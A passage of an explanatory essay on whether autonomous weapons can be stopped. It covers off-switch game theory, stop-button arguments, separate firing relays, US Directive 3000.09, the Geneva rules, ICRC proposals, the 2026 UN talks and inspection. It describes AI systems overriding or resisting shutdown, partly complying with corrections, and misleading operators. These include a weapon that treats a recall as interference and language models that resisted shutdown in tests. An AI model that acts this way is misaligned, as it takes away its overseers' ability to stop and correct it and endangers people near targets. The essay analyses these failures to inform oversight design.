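The more confident robot stops deferring once the human errs more than about 4% of the time. This may be reasonable if the robot really is right in 99% of cases. But a classifier tested on trenches may report 99% certainty in a town where it is usually wrong, and a robot that relied on it would override the officer where it most needed correcting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one ineffective. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025)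 likewise finds that, with a fallible human, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

A robot is sometimes right to ignore a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say, for example, that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not show the child a big red off switch. An armed robot that applied this reasoning would have to decide which officers lacked the judgment to be allowed to switch it off.

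The game proves that a planner's goal can give it a reason to remain stoppable, but not that a real robot will have such a goal or that its uncertainty will match its actual error rate. Even in the model, the robot defers only because it expects the human to be right often enough. An army needs a stop order to work even when the officer giving it is exhausted and has half the facts. A truce must also hold when every remaining attack would be militarily useful.

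### What the human and the robot each know

In the basic game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, gather more information and then decide for itself.

The robot also has to hear the answer correctly. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adapts an example of Russell's in which an AI assistant considers booking a hotel for a woman, Alice. The booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking her first is worth 40.5. Asking becomes the worse choice if the assistant mistakes each answer, yes or no, for the other more than about 1.2% of the time. Digital signatures would catch most such errors in a radio order, but not in a shout or a hand signal.

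*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything the robot knows. In its example, a human wants an assistant to delete some files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant knows which of the two its code will work on. The assistant can ask for permission but cannot pass on what it knows. If it always asks, the average result is worth 1. Mistakes with code for the old system do little harm, so if the assistant runs that code without asking and asks only about code for the new system, the average rises to 1.75. The best possible assistant therefore sometimes acts without asking, even when the human reasons perfectly.

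Garber and colleagues also show that an assistant that observes everything the human observes never needs to defer. An armed robot near its target may well have a better view than an officer 50 kilometres away, but it may not have received news of a truce that began ten minutes ago. The researchers found cases where giving the human more information makes the assistant defer less often.

In reply to the more pessimistic arguments, Thorstad says that a request to stop changes what the agent believes. He compares this to walking his dog, which would rather eat something foul it has found but drops it when he asks. In the truck example, suppose the robot is 90% sure that the truck carries ammunition and is about to attack when an officer who is wrong 20% of the time orders it to stop. The officer would give this order mistakenly in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of cases and correctly in 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%. The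 robot's estimate of the chance that the truck carries ammunition therefore falls from 90% to 18/26, or about 69%. Attacking is now worth about −5.4, so the robot stops.

If the officer errs 40% of the time, the chance falls only to about 86%. Attacking is still worth about +2.9, so the robot continues. In this model, the order stops the robot only if it considers the officer reliable.

Thorstad also suggests that an agent may care about respecting people's wishes as an end in itself. A robot with that concern could obey an order even if it calculated that the order was mistaken, which is closer to what an army needs. The engineers would still have to build the concern into the robot and make sure it outweighed the mission.

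### The stop-button argument about weapons

Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argue that an autonomous weapon may resist being shut down or overridden if it treats this as interference with its mission. In their scenario, a weapon has the objective to "defend at all costs". The situation calms down and its commanders try to recall it, but the weapon interprets the recall as contradicting its objective and keeps operating, which could restart the fighting. They criticise a draft text that government experts were negotiating at the UN in 2024 because it relies on human control without allowing for this possibility.

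Colijn and Podar's warning about objectives is sound. An objective to be achieved "at all costs" makes no allowance for a recall, and neither does a score of one point per gun. But the paper they cite for the stop-button problem, by Soares and colleagues, analyses idealised agents that maximise a score. They give no example of a weapon that has resisted an order to stop, and none of the accidents described earlier involved one. Some language models have resisted shutdown in tests, though clearer instructions often reduced or ended this. Thorstad considers the evidence too limited to predict what future systems would do in a catastrophe.

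Most present weapons seem to lack the planning that the argument requires. The Phalanx and the Harpy follow fixed rules. The drones in Ukraine that use learned recognition identify an object and steer towards it. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that they make long-term plans or model how their orders reach them. The stop function can therefore be kept outside the recognition software, as with the separate relay described earlier. Carey and Everitt's model allows for this case, in which the human's command shuts the machine down directly, like pulling out a plug, whatever the machine has decided.

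By contrast, *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) claims that the AI systems now entering military service interpret instructions in ordinary language, plan in several steps and coordinate with one another. The paper supports this with general research on AI agents and does not name a weapon that works this way. The claim is more plausible for software that plans missions or analyses surveillance than for software that fires a gun.

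Sahoo also describes how an agent may accept a correction but fit it into its existing plan, so that its behaviour barely changes. This failure is harder to notice than open resistance. In an invented scenario, eight drones are watching a river crossing when an enemy feeds them false sensor data about a valuable target. The commander tells them to disregard it. One drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time away from the false target.

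Sahoo would measure this by dividing the actual change in behaviour by the intended change, which gives 0.4 here. Before an army could use a system, it would need to score at least 0.6 for moderate corrections and 0.9 for large ones. Those thresholds may suit surveillance, but a cease-fire needs a score of 1, because at 0.9 a robot ordered to stop would still fire a tenth as many shots as before.

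### A planner behind a locked gate

Engineers can also fit a separate stop to a robot that plans. Sahoo wants restrictions on such agents to operate outside the part of the system that optimises, so that the agent cannot trade them off against its mission. A relay in the gun's firing circuit meets this requirement because it can block firing regardless of the value the planner assigns to it.

The relay has to be both separate from the planner and out of its reach. If the planner can install software updates on the cease-fire receiver, or control an arm that can reach the wiring, a separate relay gives much less protection than it appears to on the circuit diagram.

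A relay on the gun also doesn't stop the robot's other actions. The planner could still send the operator misleading pictures, or pass a target's position to another robot that has permission to fire. An army would have to decide which outputs a stop order should cut off. Cutting off all of them would be safest for people near the target, but the robot could then no longer report its position or drive out of the way of an ambulance.

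Time-limited authority takes away the advantage of driving behind the hill, because the relay opens when the permission runs out.

None of this helps if the person with the stop button doesn't know when to press it. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, expect successful AI to push people out of the loop gradually, first into supervising and finally into being a "killswitch operator" who monitors a weapon that is always on. Such an operator would probably know less about the battle than someone who approved each attack, and would make more mistakes about when to stop the weapon. In the off-switch game, those mistakes would weaken the robot's reason to defer, whereas a relay would obey the operator even when the operator was wrong.

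## What do military policy and international law now require?

An army's own policy or international law could require it to fit its robots with a separate relay or an expiring permission to fire. Most of the rules now in force require people to judge attacks carefully and call off unlawful ones, but few specify what the machine must be able to do.

### Directive 3000.09

The best-known national policy is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the first version from 2012. It sets the American definition of an autonomous weapon, which is based on independence rather than intelligence.

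The directive's central standard is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It sets no minimum level. According to a 2018 American government paper, the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. An officer can exercise judgment by deciding where, when and why to switch the weapon on, and does not have to approve each attack. A commander who sends a loitering munition to search for radars may therefore meet the standard without ever seeing its targets. Michael Horowitz, who headed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told reporters that the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023).

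The directive is stricter about testing. Engineers must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. If the weapon's operating state changes, for example through learning, they must test it again. This favours predictable machines, but the directive does not require readable rules or forbid learned classifiers. It sets no acceptable failure rate, so officials could decide that 300 trials were enough or ask for 300,000.

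Several provisions concern stopping an attack or a system. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get more input from an operator. Operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The Pentagon must also be able to disengage or deactivate AI systems that show "unintended behavior".

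These provisions address malfunctions better than truces. A robot that is still attacking enemy guns ten minutes into a truce, because nobody could contact it, is doing what its designers intended, though arguably no longer what its commander intends. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), in a letter to the defence secretary, describes the directive as ensuring that weapons "allow for termination". But the directive sets no maximum delay between an order to stop and the last shot, and a weapon that cannot receive orders in flight could apparently comply if its operators limited its flight time and search area before launch.

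The directive does not apply to unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, unarmed vehicles, cyber weapons or mines, which are among the hardest weapons to call off. Most of the autonomous weapons it covers need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review if the military need is urgent. A gun like the Phalanx does not need this review as long as a human supervises it and it defends a crewed ship against incoming objects. The easiest autonomous weapons to field are therefore supervised ones that shoot at other machines, much as Canning proposed.

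### Changes in 2026

A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version. Gallego worries that a quick revision could shorten testing or make it harder for operators to exercise judgment.

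The military had already changed its targeting doctrine in April, without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a new chapter on future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Humans currently initiate the actions, according to the chapter, so the change would move people from in the loop to on the loop, where Patriot crews had so little time to prevent mistakes. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That can be consistent with the chapter, since the chapter is about future systems.

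Pentagon staff do not always follow existing policies. In October, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials working on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on three of the 10 projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, although the department's guidelines encourage it. Without monitoring, nobody would notice that a weapon needs to be stopped. The sample was small, however, and some projects were at an early stage. They also included surveillance and planning tools as well as weapons.

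The Pentagon has also clashed with the AI company Anthropic. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld that designation by two votes to one in September 2026, although a California court had found a parallel one unconstitutional a month earlier. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

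### What the law of war already asks

American policy binds only American forces, but the law of armed conflict binds every side in a war and applies to autonomous weapons as it does to rifles. Its most detailed rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States, Israel and Türkiye have not joined it, though customary law contains similar duties.

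Article 36 requires a government to determine, before its army adopts a new weapon, whether international law would forbid using it in some or all circumstances. Article 57 requires commanders to do everything feasible before an attack to verify that the target is military, and to choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low. Even after an attack has begun, it "shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

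This rule is the closest that general law comes to requiring a cease-fire function, but it has two gaps. First, it applies only once the problem becomes apparent to someone. If a munition sends back no pictures, a family can walk into the target area without anyone in the army knowing. Second, people can suspend an attack only if their equipment allows it. A gun crew cannot recall a shell, and nobody considers shells unlawful for that reason.

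The law is less clear on whether an army may choose a weapon that searches for hours but has no receiver. In the ICRC's view, an attack by an autonomous weapon starts when a person activates it. By that measure, a Harpy's attack can last for hours, compared with perhaps 30 seconds for a shell's, and the duty to suspend the attack applies throughout. If an army has two munitions that differ only in whether they can receive an order to turn away, and it sends the one that can't over a town, it will struggle to argue that it took every feasible precaution. This seems a fair reading of Article 57, but no treaty states it explicitly.

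International law requires a few weapons to become harmless on their own. A Hague convention of 1907 forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. It also forbids torpedoes that stay dangerous after they miss.

A more exact rule comes from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. Since 1996, its amended mines protocol has required anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves. No more than 10% may fail to do so within 30 days, and a backup must deactivate the rest, so that no more than one mine in 1,000 still works after 120 days. Engineers can test whether a design meets the final limit. By the rule of three, testing about 3,000 mines without a failure would be good evidence that it does. These limits are a precedent for a measurable stop requirement,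 and the United States has accepted them.

### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC wants a new treaty that bans two groups of autonomous weapons and restricts the rest. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the ICRC repeated this call in November. One ban would cover unpredictable weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot adequately understand, predict and explain. Under this ban, an army could use a learned classifier only if it knew how the classifier behaves in the place of intended use.

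The other ban would cover weapons that target people. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes to prohibit any that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". This wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty that bans such mines. Besides raising the dignity objection, the ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which these weapons would not pose a significant risk to civilians or to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would get hold of them.

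Armies could use the remaining autonomous weapons only against "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, warships and military radars. A bus carrying soldiers is a military objective only because of its current use, so if the soldiers get off before the weapon arrives, the weapon hits a civilian bus. A tank's status doesn't depend on its current use in this way, so the limit also makes the machine's task more predictable. Since 2021, the ICRC has also called for limits on how long, where and on what scale such weapons operate, and for human supervision that allows "timely intervention and deactivation".

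The Phalanx could meet these conditions on the open sea. The Harpy attacks an acceptable type of target, but the version without a receiver would not meet the requirement for deactivation. The drone in Zaporizhzhia would break the rule on targets if it was looking for propane tanks at a petrol station.

The proposal has disadvantages for an army. A civilian lorry full of ammunition is a lawful target, but under this rule a human would have to select it. Like Canning's proposal, the rule does not protect a tank crew who surrender.

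### What the UN experts agreed in September

A group of government experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) began drafting elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons in 2024. It adopted them by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings, but left open whether the agreement would be binding.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the previous December, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target". Shortly before adoption, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put on record how the group understood this definition. According to a United Nations transcript, he stressed what a weapon can do, whatever its designers intended. The definition excludes a weapon if people have picked a specific group of targets, such as one formation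 of tanks, but includes it if they give it only a category and it finds the members itself. The Harpy, which looks for any enemy radar, would therefore count.

The experts' final text has weaker requirements on predictability than their July draft. The draft required these weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, which the ICRC called essential. The final text drops all four terms, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), which blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening it. In den Bosch told a preparatory meeting a week later that the measures for reducing risk still rest on a requirement that a weapon's use and "anticipated effects" in different circumstances "can be understood", according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting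 Parties*. This partly preserves the predictability requirement, since nobody can understand a weapon's anticipated effects without predicting them, but it is easier to claim to understand a robot than to show that it fails less than once in 100,000 times.

The result is vaguer about stopping a weapon. The summary by In den Bosch lists a requirement of "control and human judgment", along with measures for exercising it, but doesn't mention a power to interrupt an attack or deactivate a weapon. Before adoption, Türkiye stated that it did not read the text as requiring constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. It also understood the text to allow autonomous functions, including self-protection, within limits a human had authorised in advance. A state that takes this view could probably let a weapon defend itself while out of contact with any human.

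Human Rights Watch also reports that the final version removed references to design and development. This matters for a cease-fire because designers decide whether a munition has a receiver, and operators cannot add one once it is in flight.

### The November conference

The CCW's member states met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with these elements. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so a single objection could have blocked it.

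Early on 21 November, the conference gave the experts a two-year mandate to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, pointed out that a binding treaty is still possible. Austria had warned in September that another round of discussion alone would not resolve the remaining disagreements.

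A month before the conference, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution that called for negotiating an instrument. States could take the matter to the General Assembly and adopt a treaty by majority vote, as they did with nuclear weapons in 2017, but the main military powers might not join it. Russia told the preparatory meeting that discussing the issue outside the CCW would be counterproductive.

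Russia accepts that existing law applies to these weapons and that humans must keep control of them, but it wants each state to decide how to exercise that control. It sees no convincing case for new restrictions. This position would allow a state to decide that typing in a petrol station's coordinates before launch is sufficient control.

### The case against a new treaty

American delegations have argued at the UN since at least 2018 that the law of war already covers autonomous weapons, that autonomy can reduce civilian harm, and that it is too early to ban a technology that is still changing. They point to more accurate munitions and to ones that destroy or deactivate themselves. The United States has preferred a non-binding declaration, which it launched in 2023, under which states should be able to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways.

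Much of this is reasonable. A treaty that only repeated the duty of distinction would add little, and the ICRC also wants a treaty to do more than restate existing law. A badly worded ban could prohibit a weapon that is safer than the artillery it replaces. New rules also would not restrain an army that already ignores existing ones.

But the argument that existing law is enough is stronger for choosing targets than for stopping attacks. The law already forbids attacks on civilians, whatever the weapon. It does not specify whether a loitering munition needs a receiver, how quickly it must turn away, or what it should do when the radio fails. A treaty could settle these questions with numerical requirements, as the mines protocol did, without banning any type of software. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would also allow the humane uses that American officials have in mind, because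 a weapon could still recognise people in order to hold its fire.

### Could outsiders check that a robot will stop?

An army that promised to build stoppable robots would have to persuade others that it had done so. The CCW has no inspectors, and governments rarely publish their weapons reviews. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that, according to a 2019 report for Congress, no weapon was known to have gone through the directive's senior review. When campaigners asked a Pentagon official in January 2023 whether any had, he declined to comment on individual weapons. Congress has since required annual reports on the approval and deployment of autonomous weapons, but foreign governments benefit only if they can see the reports.

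Inspectors who examined a robot might still misjudge it. An article in Just Security points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous. A change of setting after the inspection could remove the human from the loop. Inspectors could look for such settings in the software, but Türkiye has said that the UN text should not require states to share source code or training data, and few armies would want to share them.

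A stop mechanism separate from the targeting computer would be easier to inspect. Inspectors could choose 300 robots at random from an army's stores, have its officers send each one a stop order, and check whether its relay opened. If all 300 stopped, the failure rate would probably be below one in 100, and the army would not have revealed how the robots choose their targets. The army might refuse to repeat the trials under jamming, because a rival could learn from them which jammers work. A mechanic could also bypass the relay with a piece of wire the day after the inspection.

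Investigators can more easily prove from wreckage that a robot lacked a remote stop than that its stop worked. If they find no antenna or other receiver, as with the drones that hit Zaporizhzhia, nobody could have called the drone back by radio. If they do find one, they know only that an order might have arrived. The robot's logs could show whether it did, but the army that sent the robot usually has them. Truce observers can time the last shot, but without those logs they may be unable to tell whether the robot missed the order or an officer never sent it.
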